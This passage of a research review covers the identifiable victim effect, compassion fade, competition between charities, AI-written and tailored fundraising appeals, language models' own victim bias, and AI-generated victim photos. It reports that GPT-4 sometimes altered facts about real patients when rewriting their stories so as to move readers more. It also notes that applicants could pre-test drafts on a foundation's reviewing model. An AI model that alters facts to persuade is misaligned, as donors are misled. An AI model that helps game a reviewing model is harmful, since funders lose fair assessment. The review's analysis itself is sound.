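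An experiment by Lim and DeSteno, described in Arithmetic of Compassion's *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (2019), is a better reason to take the explanation seriously. The researchers gave people a test and falsely told half of them that their scores showed they were good at caring for others. Among people who had experienced little hardship, this raised both their confidence that they could help and their compassion for a group of eight children.

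Markowitz and colleagues (2013) point out in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* that the explanations can all be partly true. But the explanations suggest different remedies. A fundraiser who blames limited attention will show one child or one family, while one who thinks gifts seem pointless to donors will explain what ten dollars can buy.

### When readers compare appeals

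In most of these experiments, each person saw one appeal, but people browsing the crowdfunding site GoFundMe see a grid of campaigns. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) used image-recognition software to count the people in the main picture of 64,024 campaigns in four countries. It compared campaigns in the same category with similar descriptions, because a campaign for a sick child and one for a college football team raise different amounts for reasons unrelated to the number of people shown.

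Campaigns with more people in the picture tended to raise slightly more money. Among pictures of up to twelve people, each additional person was associated with roughly $25 more in donations. The pattern was inconsistent, and many of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but none of the 256 estimates in the main analysis showed a significant decline.

*The Compassion Fade Effect* (2025), a summary for fundraisers, reports that the published version drew on nearly 30,000 campaigns. Donations peaked at six people and then fell. The $25 per person is less than 1% of the roughly $3,500 that the average campaign raised.

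Meier did not run an experiment, and the number of people in a picture can differ from the number who need help. Many GoFundMe donors give because a friend asked them to, without browsing, so a campaign that shows five people might raise more because it has five people sending the link to their friends. His results are therefore weak evidence that larger groups attract more money, but they make it doubtful that a picture of one person is always best.

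Laboratory studies give a clearer reason for doubt. Meier describes experiments by Garinther and colleagues in which people who saw several requests, either together or one after another, gave more to the larger groups. In another experiment, people were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 when they could compare the two, but the same amount when they saw only one of the numbers. Most people agree that it is better to help more victims, but they have trouble judging whether a number is large until they can compare it with another.

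The Swedish study with face sensors is an exception, since its students saw all three group sizes and still gave less to the larger ones. They saw eight appeals of one size before the next, which may have made the sizes harder to compare. Butts and colleagues left out studies in which people compared groups, so their average does not show whether giving still falls when people can compare group sizes.

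### Compassion fatigue

The term "compassion fatigue" originally described professional carers who lose some of their sensitivity to the people they are supposed to help. Cameron and Payne cite 1995 work by the psychologist Charles Figley that used the term this way, as well as research in which carers responsible for more people reported more compassion fatigue. Journalists and fundraisers now use the term for news audiences who stop watching reports of famine and donors who stop opening letters.

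The evidence about carers does not transfer easily to donors, because a donor can throw away an appeal letter within seconds, while a nurse on a busy ward cannot walk away from her patients.

Researchers also use the term for compassion fade, which adds to the confusion. Västfjäll and colleagues call the decline from one child to eight a "form of compassion fatigue", although that decline can occur within a single letter. Their result is therefore not evidence that donors are tired of appeals.

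A more relevant result in the paper comes from the students with sensors on their faces, who saw 24 appeals in a single session. They gave more and felt more positive near the start, regardless of which group size came first. The decline fits compassion fatigue, but the students may just have been bored, and an hour in a laboratory is very different from a year of letters.

Other evidence is less direct. *Charitable crowdfunding donation-intention estimation depending on emotional project images* (2024) cites studies in which constant exposure to negative images turned people against the advertisements and made them less helpful. But *Epidemiology of compassion* (2022), a literature review, reports that Butts and colleagues found no significant link between helping and how likely the suffering was to continue or recur. If people simply tired of unending problems, one might expect them to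 help less with lasting ones. Repeated appeals may plausibly wear donors out, but these findings do not establish how many appeals it takes or how long the effect lasts.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

People often cite the response to one photograph as an example of compassion fatigue. On September 2, 2015, people around the world saw pictures of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned while his family was trying to reach the Greek island of Kos. By then the war in Syria had killed around 250,000 people. The Swedish Red Cross had been raising money for Syrian refugees for almost a month, and daily donations to its fund then rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020).

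The fund received an average of about 34,000 kronor a day in the week before the photograph and 1.9 million a day in the week after. The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold, so the average gift must have shrunk by almost half or more, presumably because many people gave small amounts. Donations fell to about 405,000 kronor a day in the second week. By the sixth week they were at 58,000, not reliably different from the level before the photograph, although large numbers of refugees were still arriving in Sweden.

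This decline does not show that people had grown tired of seeing suffering. Newspapers moved on to other stories, and people who had given in September may have felt no need to give again in October. Showing fatigue would require evidence that a similar picture later had less effect because people had already seen the first. About a year later, a photograph of another Syrian boy, covered in dust and blood in the back of an ambulance, also "galvanized the world", according to The Conversation's *How much power can one image actually have*. That response was short-lived too, but it is slight evidence against the idea that the first photograph had used up people's compassion.

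Some of the giving also lasted. The number of people who signed up for monthly donations to the Swedish Red Cross rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January. A charity that asks for monthly donations while people are upset can therefore keep receiving money long after the feeling has gone.

The surge in donations is weaker evidence for the identifiable victim effect than it looks. There was plenty of other news about refugees that month, so nobody knows what Swedes would have given without the picture. The photograph was also one of the most widely seen of the decade, whereas charities publish thousands of pictures of children that almost nobody notices.

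### Competition between charities

A successful appeal may also take money from other charities. Adena and Hager (2024) tested this across almost all of Germany in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* They randomly split 7,686 postal codes into areas where Facebook users could see Save the Children fundraising videos and areas where they could not. The campaign ran for two weeks in November 2017, and the researchers counted donations until the end of the year.

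The researchers counted every donation to Save the Children that they could link to a postal code, whether or not the donor had clicked on the video. The count could therefore include someone who watched an appeal on a phone and sent money by bank transfer three weeks later. It also avoided counting people as new donors when they merely gave through Facebook instead of by bank transfer.

The number of gifts to Save the Children rose by about 12%. Revenue rose by about 14%, or €18 per million inhabitants per day, though the true increase could be zero. If the 14% estimate is right, each euro spent on the campaign brought in €1.45 by the end of the year.

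Adena and Hager also obtained data on online gifts to 23 charities that do similar work. In areas with the videos, these charities received an estimated €25 to €59 less per million inhabitants per day over the whole period. On the donation platform betterplace.org, donations to projects for children fell relative to those for other projects during the two-week campaign, but not reliably over the longer period.

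Taken literally, these figures mean that other charities lost more than Save the Children gained. That would be surprising, and the evidence for it is weak because the estimates for the 23 charities are very imprecise, only some are significant even at a lenient threshold, and the areas with and without videos already differed in their gifts to these charities before the campaign. Still, Adena and Hager suggest that the videos may have taken advertising space that other charities would have used, or that regular donors to other charities may have switched to Save the Children and given it less than they would have given the others.

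Even a much smaller loss would matter. The videos raised €1.45 per euro spent, or about €18 for every €12. If more than €6 of that €18 would otherwise have gone to other charities, charities as a whole spent more on the campaign than they gained from it by the end of the year, even though Save the Children would still have had good reason to run it.

The experiment also compared two videos, one meant to arouse empathy and one about how effective the charity was. The empathy video held people's attention for longer and got more clicks. It also seemed to raise more money during the campaign, but by the end of the year there was no reliable difference, and the estimate of money raised was slightly higher for the effectiveness video. Software that picks the appeal with the most clicks would have chosen the empathy video, even though it did not reliably raise more over the year.

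### What this could mean for mass-produced appeals

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to mass-produced appeals requires inference. The simplest inference is that an AI persuasion system could avoid compassion fade. Suppose a charity helps 10,000 children and writes to 10,000 people. A language model could write about a different child in each letter, so that no reader sees a second child or the total number. Charities that match each sponsor with one child have done this by hand for decades. The gain may be modest, since Swedish students with real money gave only slightly more to one child than to eight.

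The advantage could disappear if every charity did the same. Someone who opens ten emails about ten different children is looking at ten victims again, even though each email shows only one. They can also compare the emails, and people who compare appeals often prefer to help the larger group. An appeal about a whole village might then do better than another story about one child.

Competition between charities seems the more likely problem. A charity sees the donations it gains, but the losses are spread across other charities, which would find them almost impossible to notice. The expense of writing and sending letters limits how many each charity sends. AI removes much of the cost of writing but not the price of a Facebook advertisement, so appeals would probably increase most in email, text messages and chat, which are also cheap to send.

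The same reasoning applies less certainly to compassion fatigue, because the evidence for it is much weaker. If each appeal makes people slightly less willing to respond to the next, most of that harm also falls on other senders. Competition moves gifts from one charity to another, while fatigue reduces total giving. Researchers could distinguish the two with an experiment like the German one, by varying how many charities advertise in each area and counting the gifts to all of them.

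A charity that expects to write to the same people next year has at least some reason to hold back, but a criminal raising money for an invented child has almost none, because he needs each donor only once.

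## Victim stories written by language models and tailored to the reader

Caffier and colleagues measured how people responded to AI-written appeals in two preregistered experiments with Americans recruited online. Each participant saw six short posts on one page, asking for money for six real cancer charities. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three, but participants did not know this. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

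In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small, with a *d* of roughly 0.1. The larger difference is worth less than a third of a cent.

The researchers tried to give the human writers a better chance the second time. They replaced the students and graduates trained in behavioral science with 164 Americans from the same pool as the readers, asked them to write tailored posts for people like themselves, and promised $10 for each of the ten most successful posts. They reused GPT-4.5's posts. The gap still grew, perhaps because the new writers had less practice at writing. Neither group consisted of professional fundraisers.

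It is less clear that the GPT-4.5 posts would raise more money overall. Participants gave away about 80% of their bonus in the first experiment and 71% in the second, so the six posts were largely competing for the same few cents. A post could do well by taking money from another, much as Save the Children's videos may have taken money from other charities in Germany. The experiments show which posts people favor when they see six together, but someone who sees only one might give the same amount whoever wrote it.

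Participants also rated the GPT-4.5 posts as more persuasive. In the first experiment, the difference in ratings (*d* = 0.23) was more than twice the effect on donations, so a charity that tests its appeals by asking people how persuasive each one is may overestimate how much the top-rated appeal will increase donations.

GPT-4.5's posts used longer words, were harder to read, and contained more moral and more positive language than the human ones. The amount of negative language hardly differed, so GPT-4.5 did not do better by writing sadder posts. Caffier and colleagues did not test whether any of these features caused the larger gifts.

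Neither experiment varied whether a post featured an identified victim, so they did not test the identifiable victim effect either. Posts of 280 characters also leave little room to describe a victim. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and stronger ones may have a bigger advantage. In conversation, at least, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

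### Rewriting the stories of real patients

Most medical campaigns on GoFundMe tell the story of one named patient, which makes them closer to the appeals that made the identifiable victim effect famous. Marquette Today's *How AI can help and hurt when people fundraise* (2024) describes an early study in which researchers had ChatGPT rewrite more than 900 of these stories. The new versions generally scored better on automated measures of features that successful campaigns share, but those scores are weak evidence that anybody would give more.

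In *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences*, Knight, Liu and Kornish (2025) used software to label each half of the stories in 14,114 medical fundraising campaigns as sad, fearful, caring or neutral. They call the first half's emotion followed by the second's an emotion sequence, and the four labels give 16 possible sequences. Campaigns that began sad and ended caring raised about 23% more than otherwise similar campaigns without that sequence. University of Colorado Boulder's *The science behind successful holiday fundraising stories* (2025) gives the example of a story that opens with a difficult diagnosis and closes with gratitude to the friends and family who rallied around the patient.

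This is only a correlation. A patient with many loyal friends has more to be grateful for in the closing lines and also more people to ask for money. To test whether the sequence itself matters, Knight and colleagues picked 40 campaigns at random and had ten rewritten to follow each of four sequences. Ordinary people recruited online rewrote every story, as did GPT-4 and a separate group of people who started from GPT-4's version. New readers then scored the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which.

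The researchers also had ten stories rewritten with no instructions about emotion, to find out whether rewriting alone makes a difference. The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed readers' answers when asked how moved they were:

| Who rewrote the story | Sad beginning, caring ending | No instructions about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | +0.75 | −0.19 |
| People starting from GPT-4's version | +0.70 | −0.08 |
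| People alone | −0.58 | −0.55 |

Without emotional instructions, GPT-4's rewrites did no better than the original stories, so its fluent prose alone did not move readers more. Its rewrites did better when it had a plan to follow. People working alone made the stories worse with or without a plan, though they were not professional writers and had little reason to care about a stranger's campaign.

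The evidence for this plan is more mixed than it looks in the table. On GoFundMe, stories that began neutral and ended in fear raised much less than others, yet when GPT-4 rewrote stories in that order, readers were more moved by them (+0.56). Knight and colleagues think people write fearful endings when they have good reason to expect their campaign to fail. That would explain the poor results on GoFundMe, but it also raises the possibility that many kinds of strong feeling work, not just a caring ending.

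A more serious problem is that GPT-4 sometimes changed the facts. When the researchers left out rewrites that readers had flagged for added or missing information, the advantage of GPT-4 working alone shrank, and several of its effects on how strongly readers were moved were no longer statistically significant. So GPT-4 had moved readers partly by altering what they learned about a real patient. The versions that people had edited still had an advantage, and on the sad-to-caring stories it was nearly as large as before. A charity that checks each story may therefore lose very little persuasive power, but it has to pay someone to check them.

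Nobody gave money in these tests. In a separate sample of 50 campaigns, the researchers found that those scoring one point higher on how moved readers felt had raised about 9% more. If being moved caused all of that difference, GPT-4's gain of 0.75 points would increase donations by roughly 6%. This is a very rough estimate from a small sample, but it is more useful than the score itself.

Knight and colleagues also asked 396 people why the sad-to-caring stories worked. Readers of these stories felt they understood what the patient was going through, and this feeling accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase in how likely they said they were to give. Being absorbed in the story accounted for almost none of it. This fits the idea that readers respond to a person they feel they know. But every version was about the same patient, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 would have done as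 well with a story about a whole hospital ward.

Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments that come closer to testing this. Thomas Talhelm and his coauthors compared first-person appeals ("I lost my home in the flood") with third-person ones ("She lost her home in the flood"), made by either a human or an AI. The abstract of their paper, *Artificial intelligence versus human fundraisers* (2025), reports that the first and third person had different advantages depending on whether a human or an AI was asking, and that these advantages disappeared when it was unclear who needed help. A charity that uses AI may therefore have to choose between the first and third person more carefully when the victim is identified. The first person may work differently for an AI because it has not lived through the loss it describes.

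### Fitting the appeal to the reader

To tailor an appeal, the sender has to know something about the reader, use it to guess the reader's motives, and write accordingly. Caffier and colleagues tailored posts by adding a short description of the intended reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity to GPT-4.5's instructions. Other researchers have used personality traits or values. A charity also knows what each donor gave last time, but it would usually have to buy or infer details such as religiosity.

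Two psychological theories predict that tailoring a story to its reader should make it more persuasive. According to one, people think harder about messages that seem relevant to them, so a good argument has more effect. According to the other, people trust messages that appear to come from their own group. Neither theory predicts how large the benefit should be, and a reader who thinks harder may also notice when an argument is weak.

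In the experiments on cancer charities, each participant saw two generic posts, two tailored to their own group, and two mismatched posts tailored to a very different group. In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, tailored posts raised more than generic ones (13.7% of the bonus versus 11.1%), and mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones (11.0%).

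Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because people were writing for others like themselves. That could be true of the human posts, but it cannot explain any change in the response to GPT-4.5's posts, which were identical in both experiments. The researchers also found no significant evidence that the effect of tailoring on gifts depended on who wrote the post. The differences were a fraction of a cent, so chance alone may explain them.

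The ratings are more consistent. In both experiments, participants found GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and found the mismatched posts less persuasive. In the second experiment, the tailored posts were rated 4.93 out of 7, the generic posts 4.94 and the mismatched posts 4.55. Perhaps the generic posts already appealed to most people, so tailoring could add little.

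The mismatches were extreme, however. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. A charity with outdated records is more likely to get one trait wrong than all of them, so ordinary errors probably do less harm than these posts did.

Earlier studies disagree too. Caffier and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues (2024) and by Salvi and colleagues (2024) in which tailored messages from language models were more persuasive than generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who studied political messages, and Timm and colleagues (2025) found no benefit. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, since getting someone to rate a message highly is easier than getting them to act on it. Results also depend on what the tailored message is compared with. In a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues,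 people gave more after a tailored conversation with a chatbot than after an untailored one, but the untailored conversation was about an unrelated topic, so talking about charity at all might have produced the whole difference.

It probably also matters whether the trait is relevant to the cause. Cancer affects left-wing and right-wing people alike, so a writer told to appeal to one side has to find a political angle that the subject hardly needs. Religion was plainly relevant in the Indian mailing, which raised more when the beneficiary shared the reader's faith. That mailing was also tailored differently, because it matched the victim as well as the wording to the reader.

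Matching victims to readers seems both more promising for an AI persuasion system and more troubling. A charity that helps thousands of people could search its records for a beneficiary who shares each donor's religion, home region or age, without having to invent anything. But if every reader sees only victims who resemble them, people from groups with few rich donors will appear in few appeals, however great their need.

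In *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026), 40.3% of 1,020 American donors said they were uncomfortable with appeals personalized by AI. The share was almost the same in 2024 (39.8%), although far more donors now describe themselves as very familiar with AI. This discomfort may not affect how they respond to an actual letter, because someone who receives only one version has no easy way of knowing that software tailored it to them.

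None of these studies combines an identified victim, AI authorship and tailoring. Caffier and colleagues tested AI authorship with tailoring, while Knight and colleagues tested AI-written stories about identified patients without tailoring. The Indian mailing varied both the victim and the match with the reader, but people wrote the letters. The separate gains can't simply be added together to predict the combined effect. A reader who is already moved by a sick child may not need the letter to mention their own religion as well, so the combination could do little better than the story alone. The combined effect could also be larger than the sum of the separate gains, since a name and a face may matter most when they belong to somebody like the reader.

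### What a small gain is worth

Suppose a sender emails a million people and 0.1% of them give $30 each, for a total of $30,000. If tailoring the story to each reader increases the number of gifts by 10%, it brings in another $3,000. Assuming tailoring costs a tenth of a cent per message, or $1,000 in total, the sender is $2,000 better off. Any increase above about 3.3% would cover the cost.

A person who spent five minutes tailoring each message would need about 83,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work, to earn the same $3,000.

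The example may underestimate how many people respond. In a field experiment with 149,480 people, between 0.31% and 0.41% donated during a membership appeal (Nordqvist, 2026, *Volunteer recruitment emails were followed by more donations in a nonprofit experiment*). At 0.31%, the same 10% increase would be worth $9,300. People who have never heard of the charity would probably respond less often.

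Errors in the data reduce the gain. Suppose tailoring raises gifts by 10% when the sender's data about a reader is right and lowers them by 10% when it is wrong. If the data is wrong for a quarter of the readers, gifts rise by 5% overall, which leaves $500 after costs. If it is wrong for more than a third, the sender loses money compared with sending everyone the generic letter.

The sender would struggle to tell which of these situations it was in. If half of the million people received a tailored message and half a generic one, a true increase of 10% would mean about 550 gifts against 500. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the sender would need about 1.6 million messages of each kind. Most charities will never send that many comparable emails, so they will have to decide largely without evidence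 whether to tailor, which is easy to do at a price of $1,000.

This example also leaves out the cost of checking the stories. Knight and colleagues' results suggest that a person should read each story after a language model has rewritten it, and nobody can read a million. A charity could instead write one version for each of 24 groups and have someone check them all in an afternoon. The tailoring would be somewhat less precise, but the evidence that finer tailoring helps is weak. A sender who does not care whether the stories are true can skip the checking, and so has lower costs.

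### When the reader is a language model

Language models also read appeals. A charity might use one to predict how donors will react to a letter, and a foundation might use one to sort grant applications. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested whether language models show the identifiable victim effect, using 16 models and 51,955 trials across ten experiments. In the basic experiment, each model read about either an identified victim or statistical victims and said how much of an imaginary $5 it would give.

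Across 3,726 trials of this experiment, the models allocated an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones, a *d* of 0.223. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found an *r* of 0.10 for single identified victims, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, so the average model is about as biased as the people in published studies. Raiyan calls the models' effect about twice as large as the effect in people, but that comparison treats the 0.10 as a *d*. The effect in people is much smaller when researchers correct the published studies for publication bias or repeat them with large samples, and the average model then looks much more biased than people.

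One possible reason is that the models learned from the published literature and from decades of charity appeals written by people who believed in the effect. When Raiyan asked the models about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5% of the answers defined it correctly. A model that recognizes the famous Rokia experiment may just be reproducing the expected result.

The average also hides very large differences between models. These are some of the results, in dollars out of the imaginary five:

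| Model | To identified victims | To statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.36 | 3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 5.00 | 4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, before that training | 3.11 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.95 | 3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.27 | 3.95 | −0.85 |

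GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 clearly favored the statistical victims, while other leading models of about the same age, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, strongly favored the identified victim. Claude Opus 4.6 favored the statistical victims by five cents, which could be chance. Raiyan attributes the preference for statistical victims to models that specialize in reasoning, which work through a problem before answering, but the Gemini and Kimi results suggest that this description is too simple.

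That five-cent difference produces a *d* of −0.30 because a model often gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes the standard deviation tiny. The same problem weakens one of Raiyan's main conclusions, that training a model to follow instructions amplifies the effect. The two versions of Llama 3 70B have very different values of *d*, but the gap in dollars rose only from $0.86 before the training to $0.99 after it. Most of the apparent amplification comes from the trained version's more uniform answers.

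The models do not reproduce human behavior in detail either. Identifying the victims raised offers from Kogut and Ritov's students only for a single child, but it raised the models' allocations for a group of eight as well. With a full description, the models gave the child and the group the same amount, about $3.60. A lesson about the effect had made people less generous to Rokia. After such a lesson, the models gave identified victims the same amount as before and statistical victims 18 cents less, which widened the gap.

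These results matter to anyone who tests appeals on simulated readers, which are language models told to respond as people would. Raiyan gave models this instruction in most of the experiments. A charity that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare a letter about a named child with a letter full of statistics would see an enormous advantage for the child. Experiments with real people have produced conflicting results on whether that advantage exists. The simulation can't resolve that conflict, and the charity would get the opposite result from GPT-5.2. An AI persuasion system that writes thousands of appeals and keeps the ones its simulated readers rate highest could end up with appeals that suit the model's habits better than they suit donors.

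A safer way to screen appeals is to compare them with what real customers or donors have done. In *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say*, Salvador (2026) describes a method that uses a company's past campaigns to predict how people will respond to a new AI-written message. The researchers applied it to 3.3 million observations from 34 email campaigns. The method also flags messages that differ too much from the company's earlier ones, because those need a direct test. A charity that has only sent statistics would therefore still have to test its first victim story on real people.

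The other consequence, Raiyan warns, is that AI agents that advise donors or review grant applications could favor the applicant with the most moving individual story over one that would help far more people. In one experiment, the models' allocations fell as the number of victims rose, from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. No real money was involved, and an agent with a real budget and written criteria might behave differently. But even without feeling sympathy, a model can misallocate a grant if it favors applications that contain a child's name.

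Some obvious safeguards may not work. Asking the models to think step by step raised the average effect from a *d* of 0.15 to 0.41, while asking them to consider lives saved per dollar removed it (*d* = −0.05). Raiyan also recommends showing the competing causes side by side, but his own results cast doubt on this. When the models could split $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the same food crisis, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, a gap of $1.19. The gap was only 16 cents when they considered each cause separately.

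Human reviewers at different foundations have different weaknesses. If ten foundations use the same language model to review applications, an application that sways the model at one foundation will probably sway it at the others, and an applicant can test drafts on that model in advance at almost no cost. Knowing which model a foundation uses would then help an applicant more than knowing the age and religion of its trustees.

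## Generated pictures of victims, and how donors react to disclosure

Appeals like Rokia's usually put a face beside the story. People read emotions from faces and imagine themselves in the other person's place, which can lead to guilt or anger and then to a gift, according to *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, New Neuromarketing's summary of research for advertisers. Children's faces supposedly have an especially strong effect, although adding a photograph made no difference in some experiments on identified victims.

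A sender who uses an image generator needs no real person and has far more control over the picture. Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, tried the image generator Midjourney in 2023. Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023) points out that real children can't switch between happy and sad when a photographer asks, and that the light differs from one country to the next. With Midjourney, the staff could choose each child's expression and give all the pictures the same look. They did not have to travel or risk violating a child's privacy. A fraudster would have the same control over the pictures and could use them without providing any meals.

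### The dispute over generated pictures in aid campaigns

One of the first big arguments over generated pictures of victims concerned police violence. In 2023, Amnesty International published generated pictures of protests in Colombia, including one of riot police holding a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. Amnesty said it wanted to protect real protesters. In Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*, a spokesperson explained that many protesters had covered their faces because they feared the security forces, and that those who had not were still at risk.

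Amnesty had labeled the pictures as AI-generated illustrations. Critics still said that they could confuse people and damage Amnesty's credibility, and Amnesty soon withdrew them, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. If an organization that asks governments to act on its evidence publishes realistic AI-generated pictures of violence, officials may find it easier to dismiss its real photographs.

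The Red Cross has already had to deal with this kind of doubt. Ogilvy's *Not Generated by AI* describes a campaign the advertising agency made for the charity. Viewers read what look like prompts for an image generator, then learn that the photographs of suffering they are seeing are real.

The argument about poverty intensified in October 2025, when the Guardian's *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* reported that a researcher named Alenichev had collected more than 100 generated pictures of extreme poverty from social media campaigns by aid organizations and individuals. The pictures included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Critics use "poverty porn" to mean pictures that exploit poor people's suffering to raise money, and Alenichev called the new ones "poverty porn 2.0". The United Nations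 took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence after the Guardian asked about it, while a Plan International video that used generated pictures stayed online, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025).

Aid organizations use generated pictures because they are cheap and because proper consent is difficult to get. The privacy argument for them is strong when the victims are survivors of sexual violence, since a photograph could endanger them and being photographed can itself be traumatic. It is also strong for children, who cannot know what it will mean to have pictures of their suffering online for decades.

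Critics reply that a generated picture can still degrade the group it claims to show. IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (2025) argues that charities exploit the experiences of whole communities this way, even if the picture shows no real person. *The elephant in the room*, a 2024 article on images in global health, explains that image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes because they learn from millions of existing pictures of Africa, many of them biased.

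The other objection is that the picture is false, so readers who take it for a photograph give money partly because of something that never happened.

Privacy is a good reason to hide a real child's face, but a drawing protects the child as well as a photorealistic picture does, and it deceives nobody. IBT itself praises a WWF campaign that used labeled, AI-generated paintings of environmental collapse. Compared with a drawing, a photorealistic picture mostly adds the impression that the child exists, which a charity can't justify on privacy grounds. The charity could still argue that drawings raise less money and that feeding hungry children matters more than telling readers the truth, but that argument is much less comfortable to make in public.

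It is unclear how common these pictures are. In a survey by the film-making agency The Saltways, 16.4% of charities used them, according to Charity Digital's *AI image guidelines for charities*. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports that more than half of those charities did not label the pictures, and that 94% of respondents were unsure what they had to disclose. The survey had only 116 respondents, so about 19 used the pictures, and as few as ten may have left them unlabelled.

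### Charity Right's test

In *Charity Right*, a case study on a website for fundraisers, Abbas (2025) writes that generated and real pictures produced "almost identical fundraising revenue" during Ramadan in 2023, but he gives no sums.

The charity's own account, from May 2023, does not mention revenue at all. It reports only how often people saw and clicked on the advertisements:

| Pictures | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate as reported | Clicks divided by times shown |
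|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 486,901 | 723 | 0.21% | 0.15% |
| Real | 342,247 | 815 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The reported click rate for the generated pictures, 0.21%, does not match the counts. Someone may have mistakenly divided the 723 clicks on the generated pictures by the 342,247 views of the real ones, which gives 0.21%. The real photographs got 60% more clicks per view if the counts are right, but only about 14% more if the reported rates are right. In both cases they did better, as the charity concluded.

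The two accounts also disagree about where the advertisements ran and how the Reddit discussion began. Abbas says they ran on Meta, and that the charity later revealed that some pictures were generated and asked Reddit users for their opinions. The charity says the advertisements ran on Reddit and set off the discussion, which its staff stayed out of. There may have been two campaigns, but without any sums, the claim of equal revenue is weak evidence.

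Even the clicks are hard to interpret. Advertising platforms choose who sees each advertisement, so the two sets of pictures may have reached different people. The staff also left mistakes in the generated pictures to see whether Reddit users would notice, and made the children look sad to suit the text. Any of this could have changed the number of clicks. And since the charity did not label the pictures, the test cannot show how people respond when they know the pictures are generated.

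The comments are more informative than the clicks. PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023) reports that users pointed out a child with eyes of two colors, a girl with a mustache and a hand with a missing finger. One wondered how anyone could believe the charity fed hungry children if it couldn't photograph one. Charity Right says that many commenters missed the deliberate mistakes but suspected fraud because they had expected a label. It was a registered charity with a website full of real photographs, but leaving out the label made it look fake.

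### Comments on 171 generated pictures

In March 2026, the University of East Anglia published *Artificial Authenticity*, a study of 171 generated pictures from 17 organizations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% were designed to look like photographs. The most common theme was poverty (51 pictures, often of children), followed by the environment (35) and human rights (32).

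The researchers also read more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the pictures were authentic, and 122 criticized their technical quality. Less than a fifth, 80 comments, discussed the humanitarian issue. Some commenters called an environmental campaign by WWF Denmark "ecocidal" because it had used energy-intensive AI tools to promote sustainability.

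The comments alone can't establish the claim in the university's announcement that the "high-tech shortcut" to empathy is backfiring. The study counted comments, not donations, and most people who see an advertisement never comment on it. It also gives no figure for similar campaigns with real photographs. People argue about other things under charity advertisements, such as how much the chief executive earns, so perhaps only a minority of comments on real photographs concern the cause either.

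Organizations had labeled 85% of the pictures, which seems to contradict the Saltways survey, where most users did not label theirs. This is probably because researchers can easily collect labeled pictures, while an unlabeled picture gets into the collection only if somebody recognizes it as generated. The true share of labeled pictures is therefore probably lower than 85%.

Labels did not prevent criticism. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article for British aid organizations, says that people who saw labeled pictures still searched them for flaws instead of thinking about the cause. It recommends pictures that are clearly drawings or diagrams, which tend to be better received, and suggests letting the communities shown help write the prompts and approve the results. Their involvement could reduce the stereotypes, but an approved picture can still mislead a donor who thinks it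 is a photograph.

The East Anglia researchers warn in Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) that unlabeled generated pictures of poverty may lead people to donate under false pretenses. They also note that donors often reject generated pictures even when a charity uses them to protect someone. These donors want to see a real victim, who may have good reasons for not wanting to be shown.

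### What people do when they know a face is generated

Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure in a way that comments can't, because researchers can show two groups the same picture and tell only one group where it came from. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, ran three experiments with children's faces. People who knew a face was fake or AI-generated were less willing to donate. They felt less empathy for the child, and so expected to feel less guilty if they gave nothing.

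A reader who sees the label on a generated portrait learns that AI made the picture and that this particular child does not exist. Even a reader who is comfortable with AI may see no reason to feel sorry for a child who isn't real. There may be real children in the same situation, but the reader knows them only as a category, much like the statistical victims in the Rokia experiments.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024) tested labels more directly in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*. In their first experiment, 226 Americans saw an advertisement with a generated picture of someone who would receive donations. Those who saw a label disclosing the use of AI rated the advertisement's credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 among those who saw no label (*d* just under 0.4).

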